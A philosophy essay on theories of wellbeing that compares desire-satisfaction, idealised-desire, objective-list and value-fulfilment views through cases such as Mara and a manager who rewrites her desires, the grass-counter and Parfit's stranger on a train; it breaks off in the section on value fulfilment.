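# Wellbeing as value fulfilment, and what happens when an outside agent manages a person's satisfaction

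## What is wellbeing, and what does getting what you want have to do with it?

Wellbeing, which philosophers also call welfare or prudential value, is how well a life goes for the person living it. A theory of wellbeing is an attempt to explain what fundamentally makes a life go better or worse for someone. One group of theories starts from the idea that people are better off when they get what they want. Much of welfare economics rests on this idea, as does a good deal of moral philosophy since the middle of the twentieth century. The idea runs into trouble when someone else controls whether a person's desires are satisfied. An agent with enough power over a person's surroundings, information and attitudes can use methods that few people would welcome to ensure that the person's desires are satisfied. Whether the person is then well off depends on what wellbeing is and on what exactly a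 satisfied desire contributes to it.

### What the word covers

The phrase "good for" separates wellbeing from other kinds of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good for the painting. Giving money to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive it, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question.

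A morally better life can be worse for the person living it. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, the philosopher Chris Heathwood imagines Korva, a student who loves meat but comes to believe in a philosophy class that buying it from factory farms is wrong. Heathwood stipulates that she is right. In one future she keeps buying it, seldom thinks about the matter and feels good about her life. In another she gives up meat, enjoys her meals less, sees less of the friends and relatives who tease her, and loses some of her health because she doesn't know how to eat well without it. The vegetarian life is morally better, but the other life is better for Korva. This doesn't settle which one she ought to choose, all things considered.

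Meaning and excellence are also distinct from wellbeing, since pursuing a worthy cause or mastering a difficult skill can require people to sacrifice wellbeing. Happiness is harder to separate from wellbeing, partly because the word has several uses. It can mean a passing mood, contentment with one's life, or, as in Jeremy Bentham and other classical utilitarians, the balance of good and bad in a life as a whole. If happiness is a state of mind, then the claim that wellbeing consists in happiness is one theory among others and should not be part of the definition of wellbeing.

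Theories of wellbeing are about what is good for a person in itself, as opposed to what is good only because of what it leads to. Heathwood tests for the difference by imagining cases without the usual effects. If someone wins the lottery and immediately loses all the money in a bad investment, or someone with no teeth visits the dentist twice a year, neither seems to benefit. So the benefit of lottery winnings or dental check-ups must ordinarily lie in something they lead to.

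### The families of theory

Most surveys sort theories of wellbeing into three families, as Derek Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it consists in the fulfilment of the person's desires. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, perhaps knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Desire theories are the standard example of subjectivism, the view that what is good for a person depends on that person's own attitudes. A theory on which people do well by fulfilling their values, rather than any desire they happen to have, is also subjectivist.

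The scheme is convenient but a bit crude. Samuel Clark, in *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being*, complains that it leaves out important theories and that the objective list category just collects whatever doesn't fit elsewhere. One omission is L.W. Sumner's view that wellbeing is satisfaction with one's life, provided the satisfaction does not rest on fundamental errors. On that view, a woman who is happy only because she wrongly believes her husband adores her lacks wellbeing.

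It also helps to distinguish which things are good for people from why they are good for them. A hedonist and a desire theorist may agree that pleasant evenings make a life better, but the hedonist thinks this is because the evenings are pleasant, and the desire theorist thinks it is because the person wanted them. The distinction matters when someone can supply the enjoyment without the thing the person wanted, or can change what the person wants. It is easy to overlook in ordinary life, where people mostly want what they enjoy.

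### Why desire theories attract economists and philosophers

Before the twentieth century, few people defended the idea that wellbeing consists in getting what you want. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates' opponent Callicles recommends letting one's desires grow as large as they can and then satisfying them all. Thomas Hobbes was more sympathetic to the idea, and wrote in *Leviathan* that a man calls good whatever he desires. According to Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, the view took root in the early to mid twentieth century, perhaps most deeply among economists. A.C. Pigou, one of the first welfare economists, held in 1920 that welfare consists of states of consciousness. Because he needed something he could measure, he proposed using money to measure those states indirectly, with desires and aversions as the link between the two. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness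 and treated satisfied preferences as welfare itself rather than as a sign of it. In 1977 John Harsanyi called the underlying principle "preference autonomy". It holds that the final test of what is good for an individual can only be that individual's own wants and preferences.

Replacing pleasure with preference satisfaction had large practical benefits. Pleasure is inside people's heads and hard to compare between people. Choices seem to reveal preferences, so an economist can rank them, construct a utility function for each person and put a money value on their satisfaction. Cost-benefit analysis still works this way, using willingness to pay to indicate what people prefer. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that welfare is preference satisfaction, because people's preferences are not always self-interested and because false beliefs may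 lead people to prefer what is worse for them. Cost-benefit analysis therefore appears to rely on a mistaken theory of wellbeing. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, extends the criticism to informed and rational preferences. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that economists may still rely on preferences as long as they are reasonably consistent and based on reasonably accurate information.

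Part of that dispute depends on Fumagalli's distinction between preferences as what welfare consists in and preferences as evidence of welfare. Hausman and McPherson offer the evidential view in partial defence of welfare economics. On this view, people's preferences are a good guide to their welfare when they are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of what benefits them. Tampering with a person's preferences then makes those preferences worse evidence of that person's welfare. If welfare consists in satisfied preferences, there is no further fact about welfare for the tampering to obscure.

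The most influential philosophical argument for the desire theory comes from Peter Railton, who claimed in 1986 that whatever is good in itself for a person must connect with what that person would find compelling or attractive, at least if rational and aware. It is hard to believe that we can benefit people by giving them things that don't appeal to them and never will. Desiring something is the plainest way of finding it attractive, so Railton's principle suggests that wellbeing depends on desire. The principle also allows a reply to the objective list theory. Nearly everyone wants friendship and knowledge, which would explain why they look good for everyone. If a rare person truly has no interest in them, it is at least as plausible that they don't benefit that person as that they do. Some philosophers are also drawn to the desire theory because it fits easily with a naturalistic picture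 of the world, in which being good for someone might just be being desired by that person.

A desire theory also leaves less room than hedonism for overruling people about their own lives. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, finds it arrogant to insist that a life full of friendship, truth and solitude is going badly because it lacks pleasure, when those are the things the person wants. The theory also has an answer to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives a person any experiences they like, though nothing they experience is real. Someone who wants to write a great novel does not get what they want by hallucinating that they have written one.

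An objection to desire theories goes back to Aristotle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry endorses it. People want to write a great novel because they think it is worthwhile, rather than thinking it is worthwhile because it would satisfy a desire. If desires follow judgements about what is good, then desire theorists have the explanation backwards, and causing someone to want a thing does not by itself make it good for them. Desire theorists can reply that even when a person wants something because they think it is good, what makes it good for them may still be that they want it. Neither side has a decisive argument.

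### The simple theory

The simplest form of the desire-satisfaction theory, which Heathwood calls Simple Desire Satisfactionism, holds that whenever a person desires that something be the case, and it is the case, the person has a satisfied desire and is thereby better off. The person doesn't have to feel anything. The word "satisfaction" misleads people here because it also means contentment. Satisfying a desire is more like satisfying the terms of a contract. If a woman wants her sister to survive an operation abroad, her desire is satisfied as soon as the sister pulls through, even if the news takes hours to reach her. The news will probably bring relief, but on this theory the relief is not what satisfies the desire.

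Almost all desire theorists count only intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake, and exclude instrumental desires, which are desires for things as a means to something else. In one of Heathwood's examples, a woman wants snow in the mountains only because she has a skiing trip coming up. She has to cancel the trip, so when the snow falls, she gets what she wanted but is no better off. The restriction is open to question, though, because a father may want to see top marks on his son's report card only as a means to something else, yet he seems to benefit when they arrive.

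Strength comes in next. Most or all desire theorists agree that satisfying a stronger desire brings a greater benefit and frustrating it a greater harm. In Heathwood's scoring, the value of a satisfaction equals the intensity of the desire, and the value of a frustration is the same number with a minus sign. He wrote the rule for a variant theory on which what counts is whether the person believes the desire satisfied, but it carries over to the simple theory with truth in the place of belief. For a person whose intrinsic desires have strengths s₁ to sₙ, wellbeing at a given time is

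W = v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + … + vₙsₙ

where each v is +1 if the desired state of affairs is the case and −1 if it is not. The score for a life is the sum over all its satisfactions and frustrations. (Some desire theorists prefer to ask which whole life the person most wants to lead, and the answers can differ, since a person may prefer a life with less satisfaction in it.) The formula presupposes strengths that one can add together, which is a large assumption, and desire theorists have not settled whether a desire should count for more the longer someone holds it.

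### The manager and Mara

Suppose an outside agent, the manager, controls a person's surroundings, information or attitudes and uses that control to increase the person's satisfaction. The manager could be a parent, a state, a hypnotist or an imaginary being. A desire is satisfied when what someone wants is the case, so the manager can either change the world to fit the person's desires or change the desires to fit the world. It can also leave both alone and change appearances, so that the person falsely believes their desires are satisfied.

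Suppose Mara wants a real friendship (strength 8), a finished book (6) and a garden (2), each for its own sake. She wants the book to be finished, no matter who writes it. She has the friendship but not the other two, so her score is 8 − 6 − 2 = 0.

If the manager completes the book and plants the garden, Mara's score rises to 8 + 6 + 2 = 16. If it only persuades her that the book is at the printer's and that a garden is flourishing behind a house she never visits, her score stays at 0, however pleased she is. But the manager could also replace her desires for the book and the garden with two others of the same strength: that the bakery on her street stay open (6) and that the hills outside her town be green (2). Both are already satisfied, so her score is 16 even though nothing outside her mind has changed.

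| What the manager does | Score on the simple theory | Score if believed satisfaction counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Supplies the book and the garden, and Mara knows it | 16 | 16 |
| Deceives her about both | 0 | 16 |
| Replaces both desires with ones already satisfied, as she knows | 16 | 16 |

The last column follows Heathwood's own variant and shows the advantage of the simple theory's truth requirement. Under that requirement, the manager can't make Mara better off by deceiving her. If she also has an intrinsic desire not to be deceived, the lie makes her worse off.

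Mara may also want nobody to meddle with her desires, but that desire gives her much weaker protection. A manager that can delete her desire for a garden can delete her desire to be left alone in the same session, so no frustration remains to subtract. Her old desires could lower her score if they still counted after she lost them: the missing book and garden would subtract 8, leaving her at 8 instead of 16. Heathwood gives a reason not to count them. Suppose a man wants rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party for most of his life, but changes his mind a week before and wants easy listening. Playing him rock and roll anyway would be no kindness. If only present desires count, Mara's score stays at 16.

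On the simple theory, Mara does as well with two rewritten desires as with her book and her garden. Most people will feel that these outcomes are not equally good for her, and critics of desire theories have long pressed related cases, such as subliminal advertising that makes people want a gadget they had no use for. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood discusses artificially aroused desires along with ill-informed, irrational, base and pointless ones, and argues that none of them refutes a theory based on the desires people actually have. A defender of the simple theory can likewise accept the tie in Mara's case. The formula includes only how strong her desires are and whether what she wants is the case, so anyone who rejects the tie has to find something else that she lacks when her desires are rewritten. The usual first repair is to count only idealised desires, those she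 would have if she were informed and rational.

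## Can getting what you want fail to be good for you?

Satisfied desires can look worthless or harmful even when nobody has tampered with them. A thirsty walker may want to drink from a river that will make him ill, a patient may want to skip the dentist, and many people badly want a purchase that bores them within a week. Many philosophers think such cases refute any theory of wellbeing that counts the desires people actually have. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood quotes James Griffin, who found the objection "overwhelming", then tries to answer it.

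As Heathwood lays it out, the objection is that some desires are defective, meaning that satisfying them does not make the person better off. The simple theory implies that no desires are defective, so the theory is false. One difficulty for both sides is that "defective" covers very different desires. Some rest on false beliefs, some are compulsions, some concern a stranger the person will never meet again, and some are for activities that seem pointless however well anyone understands them. A change to the theory that deals with desires based on false beliefs may not deal with desires about strangers.

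### Worse in the long run

Suppose the walker wants, for its own sake, to quench his thirst within the hour, and doesn't know that the river is polluted. This desire has a strength of 5, and the illness he would get from drinking would frustrate other desires with a total strength of 40. If he drinks, he scores 5 − 40 = −35. If he stays thirsty, he scores −5. So the simple theory already implies that drinking is bad for him.

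Heathwood argues that the critics confuse two ways of being bad for someone. A thing is bad all things considered if the person's life would go worse with it than without it. It is intrinsically bad if, of two otherwise identical lives, the one that contains it is worse. The drink is bad all things considered. To test whether it is also intrinsically bad, Heathwood compares the life of a man who drinks with that of a man who doesn't, but only up to a few minutes after the drink, before any illness begins. The man who drank has had everything the other man had, plus a quenched thirst, so it is hard to see how he could be worse off so far. Heathwood applies the same test to the dentist appointment. If the patient were going to die just after it whatever he did, he would do better to spend his last minutes on something he enjoys.

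This seems right about mistakes and weakness of will, and it explains some of the advantage of cultivated tastes. Someone who loves only Muzak, the bland recorded music of lifts and waiting rooms, may tire of it and have nothing to replace it with. A lover of Mozart may want the music more intensely and so gain more from hearing it. But Heathwood holds that if twins spend an hour in a waiting room, one happily listening to Muzak and the other to a piano concerto, and their desires are equally strong, they are equally well off for that hour.

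Some things we want disappoint us when we get them. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called these "Dead Sea apples", which turn to ashes when eaten. On Heathwood's version of the simple theory, getting something benefits a person only if they still want it when it arrives, the same rule that applied to rock and roll at the fiftieth birthday party. He gives the example of someone who watches late-night advertisements and starts to want a vacuum device that cuts hair. If the buyer no longer wants the device when it arrives, getting it does them no good. If they are delighted with it, Heathwood thinks it benefits them, even though an advertiser aroused the desire.

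A stranger case is the man who feels guilty about past crimes, wants to be badly off, and takes a tedious job to make sure of it. Heathwood counts the satisfaction of that desire in the man's favour and sets it against the boredom and drudgery, which involve wanting all day to be doing something else. These frustrations have to outweigh the satisfaction, since otherwise the man wouldn't be badly off. But the theory gives him no consistent score if he has two frustrated desires of strength 3 and a desire of strength 10 that his score be below zero. Without that last desire, his score is −6. If he is badly off, the desire is satisfied and his score becomes −6 + 10 = 4, so he isn't badly off. If he isn't badly off, the desire is frustrated and his score becomes −6 − 10 = −16, so he is.

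Heathwood replies that the same kind of contradiction arises without any theory of wellbeing when a person's only desire is that none of their desires be satisfied. That is true, and it suggests that the problem lies in desire itself. But a hedonist has no difficulty with the guilty man, because his pleasures and pains determine how well he is doing, and his wish to do badly doesn't change that.

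### Idealised desires

Most desire theorists have preferred to change the theory. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, observed that they seemed to agree on counting idealised desires instead of actual ones. Sidgwick counted what people would desire if they knew in advance how it would strike them once they got it. John Rawls looked to the plan of life a person would choose after careful reflection on the relevant facts. Richard Brandt counted the desires that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his name for confronting the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly. None of these accounts would count the walker's desire to drink from the river.

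The simplest version of the idea cannot explain why the walker would benefit greatly from learning about the river, since someone who already knew everything would have no desire to learn anything. Peter Railton avoids this problem by appealing to what the informed person would want their uninformed self to want. He defines a person's good as "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he looked at his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, suggests calling this an "ideal advisor" account, since it is as if the informed self were advising the actual one.

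Critics doubt that full information is a coherent idea. David Velleman argued in 1988, against Brandt, that the facts alone don't settle what a person would want after taking them in. The same facts can move someone differently as statistics, a story or a film, and no presentation is uniquely correct. David Sobel raised a related problem in 1994. To compare possible lives properly, the informed person would need to know what each is like from the inside, but some lives depend on ignorance of the others. Someone who has lived in several cities can't find out what it is like to live contentedly in a closed religious community, unaware of any alternative. Even if a person could live each life in turn, forgetting it before starting the next, and recall them all at the end, it is far from clear that they would rank the lives in a single, stable order.

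Even if such a person is possible, it isn't obvious why anyone should defer to them. Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a mind able to absorb all this information might differ so much from the actual person that its wishes would have no authority for that person. Sobel raised the possibility that the informed self might regard an ordinary life as most people regard life after a severe brain injury, and prefer that it end. Heathwood, in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), refers readers to both and judges that idealised theories are untenable because of their problems.

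That verdict is a little hasty, because an idealiser can require less information. The walker needs to know only one fact about the river, and no one has to live a thousand lives to tell him. But it is hard to say which facts count. If they are the facts that bear on what is good for the walker, the theory presupposes an account of what is good for him, which is what it is supposed to explain. If they are whatever facts would change what he wants, the theory counts too many. A vivid enough lesson in the microbiology of kissing might permanently put someone off it, but few would conclude that kissing had never been good for them.

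Murphy thinks this move is unnecessary. He argues that the simple theory has a principled way to handle desires based on false beliefs, and that a false belief in a desire's history is no reason to discount the benefit of satisfying it. To illustrate the second claim, suppose a woman takes up the cello because she wrongly believes her grandmother played, and comes to love playing for its own sake. It would be odd to say that playing does her no good because she was wrong about her grandmother.

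### Wanting a thing that has no appeal

Information doesn't help much with compulsions. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man disposed to turn on any radio he sees turned off. Quinn thought the man has no reason to turn them on. Yet if the disposition counts as a desire, and satisfying desires is what makes a life go well, each radio he turns on adds to his wellbeing. So does each injection taken by Derek Parfit's contented addict, whose desire was deliberately created. Totalling satisfactions over a lifetime makes the problem worse, because the man could turn on a great many radios and each one would count.

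Heathwood's later paper offers a different repair by distinguishing two senses of "want". In an example he borrows from Justin Gosling, a man who has worked all morning longs for a walk in the country. As he gets up to go, a note arrives from a deeply depressed friend, and with a sinking heart he goes to sit with the friend instead. He will say afterwards that he didn't want to visit the friend at all. But he freely chose to, so in some sense he must have wanted to visit more than he wanted the walk. Heathwood thinks both statements are true. In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever they are disposed to try to bring about, and they want one thing more than another if they would choose it over the other. In the sense of genuine attraction, a person wants what appeals to them, and the desire is as strong as the appeal. Heathwood proposes to count only genuine attraction.

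The radio man then gains nothing, because turning on radios doesn't appeal to him. The proposal also gives sensible results in some everyday cases. Suppose two friends both badly want the last slice of pizza, and one lies about being full so that the other can have it. If choices reveal what people most want, the liar got what they most wanted and sacrificed nothing. Most people would say the liar gave up something good for them, which follows if attraction is what counts. Similarly, a smoker who fights his cravings for a month gets what he would choose at every moment, because he would choose not to smoke. Yet he would surely call the month dreadful, and Heathwood can agree, since the smoker was attracted to cigarettes throughout.

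Heathwood's last problem case is an example from Fred Feldman. Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton when she overhears someone remark how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees, and now wants not to be eaten by one. If a desire's strength is measured by what she would choose, this one is very strong, because she would put it ahead of nearly anything else she wants that day. It is also satisfied, so a theory that counts it implies that overhearing the remark greatly benefited her. But Lois knows that no dinosaur is coming and feels nothing about it either way, so on the attraction theory the remark doesn't affect her wellbeing.

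One objection to the attraction theory is that attraction is much harder to measure than behaviour. Economists like the behavioural sense of desire because they can observe choices. Heathwood reasonably replies that being easy to measure isn't evidence that a theory of welfare is true. Someone might also object that his theory leaves out too much. Suppose a being pursues goals, such as winning at chess, but finds nothing appealing and minds nothing when it loses. Heathwood holds that winning doesn't benefit it. He suspects that people who disagree are picturing someone like Spock from *Star Trek*. He points out that Spock has been known to cry, which suggests that Spock does mind some things.

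### Strangers, stars and prime numbers

Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train who has a disease believed to be fatal. He feels for the stranger and strongly wants him to recover. The stranger does recover, but they never meet again and Parfit never finds out. According to the simple theory, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he found implausible. Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, borrows odder examples from other philosophers and adopts them as his own desires. He wants people to flourish in the 29th century, the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, and Napoleon's favourite colour to have been blue.

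These desires are a bigger problem for the simple theory than the river case. Heathwood defends the theory against defective desires but thinks it is probably false because of remote ones. Idealising the desires doesn't help, since a well-informed and decent person would still want the stranger to recover. Counting only desires that involve genuine attraction doesn't help either, because the sympathy in Parfit's example may be warm. A desire theorist could count only satisfactions that the person believes have occurred, but on that variant Mara scores 16 when the manager deceives her about her book and her garden. Requiring awareness may not solve the problem anyway. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, supposes that the traveller goes on hoping for years and then hears about the recovery when it happens. It still doesn't seem to Barrett that the satisfied desire makes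 the traveller better off.

Parfit suggested counting only desires about one's own life. Lukas replies that the traveller's desire can be reworded to pass this test, as a desire to live a life in a world where the stranger recovers. That desire is about his own life, but it is no more relevant to his wellbeing than the original. Griffin instead counted only the desires that become a person's central aims, so that a father benefits when his children prosper but gains nothing from a stranger's success. This is more promising, but it needs an account of what makes a desire a central aim. Intensity isn't enough, since Lukas wants very intensely that the earth stay in its orbit, but keeping it there isn't one of his projects.

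Barrett's solution is to count only what people want for their own sake. Philosophers usually treat a desire as a relation between three things: an agent A who wants a state of affairs x with strength s. Barrett adds a fourth, the target t, for whose sake the agent wants it:

D(A, x, s, t)

A father who wants his daughter to win an award may want it for her sake or for his own, and she would have reason to complain if it were only for his own. The agent, the award and the strength of the desire can be the same in both cases, so Barrett concludes that the difference must lie in the desire's target, the person for whose sake the father wants the award. On this view, satisfying a desire benefits the person who has it only if that person is also its target. If a traveller wants a stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, the recovery does not benefit the traveller.

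Barrett argues that two desires can differ in whose sake they are for even when neither serves a further aim. If a friend's child is in danger, you can want the child to be safe as an end, either for the child's sake or for the parents' sake. Barrett uses this to answer the objection that the two fathers merely have different further aims, one wanting to feel successful as a parent and the other wanting his daughter to feel proud. A harder objection is that wanting something "for my own sake" just means wanting it as part of my own good, in which case the theory explains wellbeing in terms of wellbeing. Barrett denies that the theory is circular and takes the target to be a basic feature of desires that needs no further analysis. Whether readers accept this depends on whether they can understand the target without already thinking about benefit.

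Lukas prefers to accept the odd result. On his view, the combination of Parfit's wanting the recovery and its happening is good for Parfit, but the recovery by itself isn't. Shelly Kagan, however, found it "overwhelmingly plausible" that benefiting someone must change that person's body or mind, which one extra atom in a distant galaxy doesn't do. Lukas replies that a person is distinct from their life. An exact duplicate of you, alone in an otherwise empty universe, would share all your bodily and mental features but not your life, since it would have no friends, job or town. A life extends beyond the person living it, so it may well include the match between what that person wants and what is the case.

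This shows that a remote satisfaction could belong to a life, but not that it makes the life better, since many things belong to a life without improving it. Lukas has a point, though, about what a restriction might give up. If someone devotes thirty years to an institution and it collapses a month before her death while friends hide the news, many people think her life went worse for it. Desire theorists can agree only because they count distant and unknown events.

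### The man who counts grass

Rawls described a man whose only pleasure is to count blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. He is otherwise intelligent and earns his living solving difficult mathematical problems. None of the repairs so far excludes his counting, because he makes no mistake about grass, likes counting it, and counts it for his own sake. As Barrett notes, this problem is separate from that of remote desires, because the counting fills the man's days and still seems worthless. Rawls, who idealised desires, accepted that on his view counting grass is this man's good.

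Heathwood also accepts that the grass-counter's life is going well for him. He thinks people sense that something is missing from the life and mistake it for wellbeing. Lives can rank high or low in virtue, dignity, achievement and excellence as well as in how good they are for the person, and the grass-counter's life ranks very low in excellence. On Heathwood's view, dragging him off the lawn would still harm him. Heathwood says the same of a terrorist who delights in the suffering of children and gets plenty of it: the man is vile, but his life is going well for him. Heathwood argues that such cases outrage people partly because someone so horrible is doing well, and that anyone who denies he is doing well can't explain the outrage.

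For the terrorist this is persuasive. The grass-counter is harder, because there is no injustice to explain. Parents looking at a newborn child hope that the child won't spend its life counting grass, and they seem to hope this for the child's own sake. Heathwood's answer is that people who love someone want more for them than wellbeing. They also want them to be good and to achieve something. He may be right, but a critic can just as well say that wanting these things for the child's sake is wanting the child to be well off. The example alone can't decide between them. (Value fulfilment theorists ask instead how the counting fits with the man's emotions and with whatever else he cares about.)

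Objective-list theorists hold that the grass-counter is missing things that are good for him whether he wants them or not. Parfit's sample list included moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge and the awareness of true beauty. Such a list directly explains why the grass-counter seems badly off. Unless something is added to it, it also implies that giving someone children and an education in the arts could be good for them even if they hated all of it.

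Many philosophers who believe in objective goods also require the person to respond to them. Robert Adams, in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), takes a person's good to be the enjoyment of what is excellent. Badhwar, in *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being*, defines wellbeing as happiness in a worthwhile life. Such a life requires autonomy (the disposition to think for oneself about important matters) and what she calls reality-orientation (the disposition to seek the truth about them and live accordingly). On her view, wellbeing requires good values that the person enjoys and approves of, and no amount of enjoyment makes up for bad values.

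Subjectivists find this sort of view elitist and bossy. Badhwar answers that her view requires no great intellectual or artistic achievement, and that everyone capable of wellbeing can think for themselves and face facts to some degree. She also denies that objective values license anyone to impose them, because values benefit people only once they find them attractive enough to adopt as their own. Pushing someone into a worthwhile life "kicking and screaming" therefore does nothing for their wellbeing. L.W. Sumner asks who is to decide which goals are worthwhile. Badhwar replies that if there are objective standards, anyone who knows them can apply them. This is correct, but Sumner was partly questioning whether such standards exist.

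Parfit suggested a similar hybrid, on which a person benefits only when something is worth having and the person also wants or enjoys it. Any view that requires both has trouble with matters of taste. Someone who likes cinnamon and dislikes nutmeg isn't responding to cinnamon's superior merits, yet it seems better for them to get the cinnamon. On a more permissive hybrid, either element can benefit a person without the other. A child who has to learn to read and never enjoys it still benefits from reading, and the grass-counter benefits from counting grass, though much less than he would from a pursuit worth his devotion. This fits most people's judgements about the cases, but its defenders have to say how much an unenjoyed good weighs against an enjoyed trifle, and they have no formula for that as tidy as the simple theory's.

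### Must a person's good engage that person?

Subjectivists are suspicious of objective lists because of Railton's requirement that a person's good connect with what would attract that person. He wrote that a conception of someone's good that failed to engage them would be "intolerably alienated". Philosophers often treat this requirement as the standard reason to reject objective theories. Alwood thinks it can't justify rejecting them, because philosophers use it to mean several different things. It might mean that a benefit must suit the person, have the person's authority behind it, not be something the person is alienated from, or not leave the person indifferent.

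Alwood deals briefly with two of these arguments. The claim that a person's good should suit them is true but vague, and objectivists can accept it. Anyone who demands that people authorise their own good is just asserting subjectivism against those who deny it. The interesting argument concerns alienation. Suppose John believes that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. When one of his ordinary desires is satisfied, he admits that he got what he wanted but insists that it did him no good. A desire theorist has to say that John is mistaken. If he makes this mistake all the time, and his feelings also fail to track the real improvements in his life, then he is alienated from what the desire theorist takes to be his good. Alwood concludes that every theory must allow some alienation, since people can hold a false view about wellbeing whichever view is true.

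A desire theorist can answer that John isn't completely alienated, because he did want the thing. Alwood accepts this, but suggests that hedonists can give the same answer, because no one can be completely alienated from their own pleasure while feeling it. So a ban on complete alienation doesn't favour desire theories over every objective theory, and a ban on substantial alienation excludes desire theories too.

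John's case is weaker against what Railton actually wrote. Railton required that a person's good attract them, and John may be attracted to ordinary things while holding a theory that denies they benefit him. The case challenges Railton only if we also suppose that John's feelings don't respond to these things, and on Heathwood's later theory a desire without feeling wouldn't count anyway. Alwood's argument also does little to support the view that knowledge benefits people who have no interest in it, because he defends the kind of objective theory in which pleasure or good feeling is part of every benefit.

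If nothing can benefit people without moving them emotionally, desire theories do worse than hedonism. The woman whose sister survives an operation abroad has her desire satisfied before she hears the news and feels anything about it. Railton's own account has the same feature, since an ideal advisor may want something for the actual person that gives that person no good feeling. Alwood takes this as evidence that nothing benefits people without improving their experience. Desire theorists who reject Nozick's experience machine will want to resist this conclusion, but then they can't object that objective goods sometimes fail to move people.

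### What a manager could do with the facts

If wellbeing depends on idealised desires, the manager can't improve Mara's life by misleading her about what is worth pursuing. Suppose the manager falsely tells her that the soil behind her house is poisonous, and she stops wanting a garden. On the simple theory, her lack of a garden no longer counts against her wellbeing, but on an idealised theory it still does, because she would want the garden if she had accurate information.

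But the manager doesn't have to mislead her. Idealising starts with a person's existing desires and dispositions, adds information and removes errors of reasoning. The result depends on those desires and dispositions, which is why the grass-counter can know everything about lawns and still want to count the grass. So the manager can change Mara's dispositions first and then tell her the truth about everything, including what it did. Suppose it leaves her friendship alone (8) and replaces the book and the garden with a love of counting grass, at a strength of 30. She scores 8 + 30 = 38, compared with 16 if the manager had supplied the book and the garden. A desire created by conditioning might fade once she learned where it came from, and Brandt's test would then exclude it, but whether it fades depends on her psychology, which the manager controls.

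The restriction to genuine attraction makes the manager's job harder, because Mara would have to like counting grass, not just feel compelled to do it. Barrett's restriction adds that she must want to do it for her own sake. A manager with enough power can arrange both. Heathwood denies that a desire is defective just because an objectionable process produced it. If someone objects that the desire isn't really hers, he replies that he can only understand this to mean that it conflicts with many of her other desires. The manager can prevent that conflict.

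An objective-list theorist can say that the grass isn't worth loving, but that reply wouldn't work if the manager had instead given Mara a love of the violin, along with a violin and a good teacher. Badhwar might ask whether Mara still thinks for herself about important matters, and apart from this one episode perhaps she does. The violin is worth loving and she loves it, so if the exchange was bad for her, the reason must be something else, perhaps how she came to love it or what happened to the things she cared about before. The same difficulty arises without a manager when people learn to want little because little was available to them.

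## What changes if values count rather than desires?

In the theories discussed so far, each of a person's wants counts separately. The stronger a want is, the more it counts, however badly it fits with the rest of what the person cares about. A manufactured love of counting grass could therefore do more for Mara than her book and her garden together. Value fulfilment theorists think that people do well by succeeding at what they value, and that people want many things they don't value. Valerie Tiberius and Jason Raibley have developed this idea in detail, at first separately and more recently together.

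### Wanting a cigarette

A smoker who is trying to quit probably wants a cigarette badly and wishes he didn't. Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, uses this example to distinguish valuing from wanting, then considers what valuing could be. One suggestion is that valuing something means wanting to want it. But a person can also want not to want to want it, and so on, and it is unclear why the second of these levels should determine what the person values. Another suggestion is that valuing something means judging it good. But plenty of people value finishing a marathon without having any view about whether marathons are objectively good, and a man who represses his homosexuality may judge sex with women worthwhile without wanting it.

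On Raibley's own account, a person values something when they have a favourable attitude to it, such as wanting, liking or loving it, and stably identify with that attitude. Identifying with an attitude means feeling that it is one's own, approving of it wholeheartedly, and treating it as justifying what one does. The smoker doesn't identify with the craving in any of these ways. The person must also know roughly what the thing is. On this view, a man doesn't really value a healer if his devotion would end once he learned that the healer has no medical training.

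Tiberius, in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, gives a similar account but puts more weight on planning. In her example, a woman who values being a parent plans time with her child, enjoys that time, and is disappointed when she misses the child's ballet recital. When she thinks about how well her life is going, she considers how she is doing as a parent. So valuing something means treating it as relevant to how well one's life goes, and caring about it stably in feeling, motivation and judgement together. When these don't line up, the person values the thing only partly.

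Value theories differ from desire theories on the smoker's month without cigarettes. On Heathwood's attraction theory the month goes badly for him, but on a value theory his cravings don't count in themselves. If he values being free of the habit, then each day he holds out, he succeeds at something he cares about. People who have quit smoking may see some truth in both verdicts. A value theorist can allow for this, since Raibley also counts people's emotional states as directly good or bad for them.

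The intensity of a desire also matters less on a value theory. A diner waiting for ketchup may briefly want it more intensely than he ever wants anything in his career. But nobody consistently regards a wish for ketchup as representing who they are, so getting it does the diner very little good. A value's importance depends partly on the strength of the attitude and partly on how stably the person identifies with it, and Raibley gives no formula for combining the two.

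### Succeeding at what you value

In *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018), Tiberius argues that a life goes well to the extent that the person pursues and fulfils appropriate values over time. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she considers a value appropriate if it suits the person's desires and emotions, the person endorses it on reflection, and the person can fulfil it together with their other values over time. If a college lecturer says she values her job, but teaching and committees make her steadily more miserable, that value doesn't suit her emotions.

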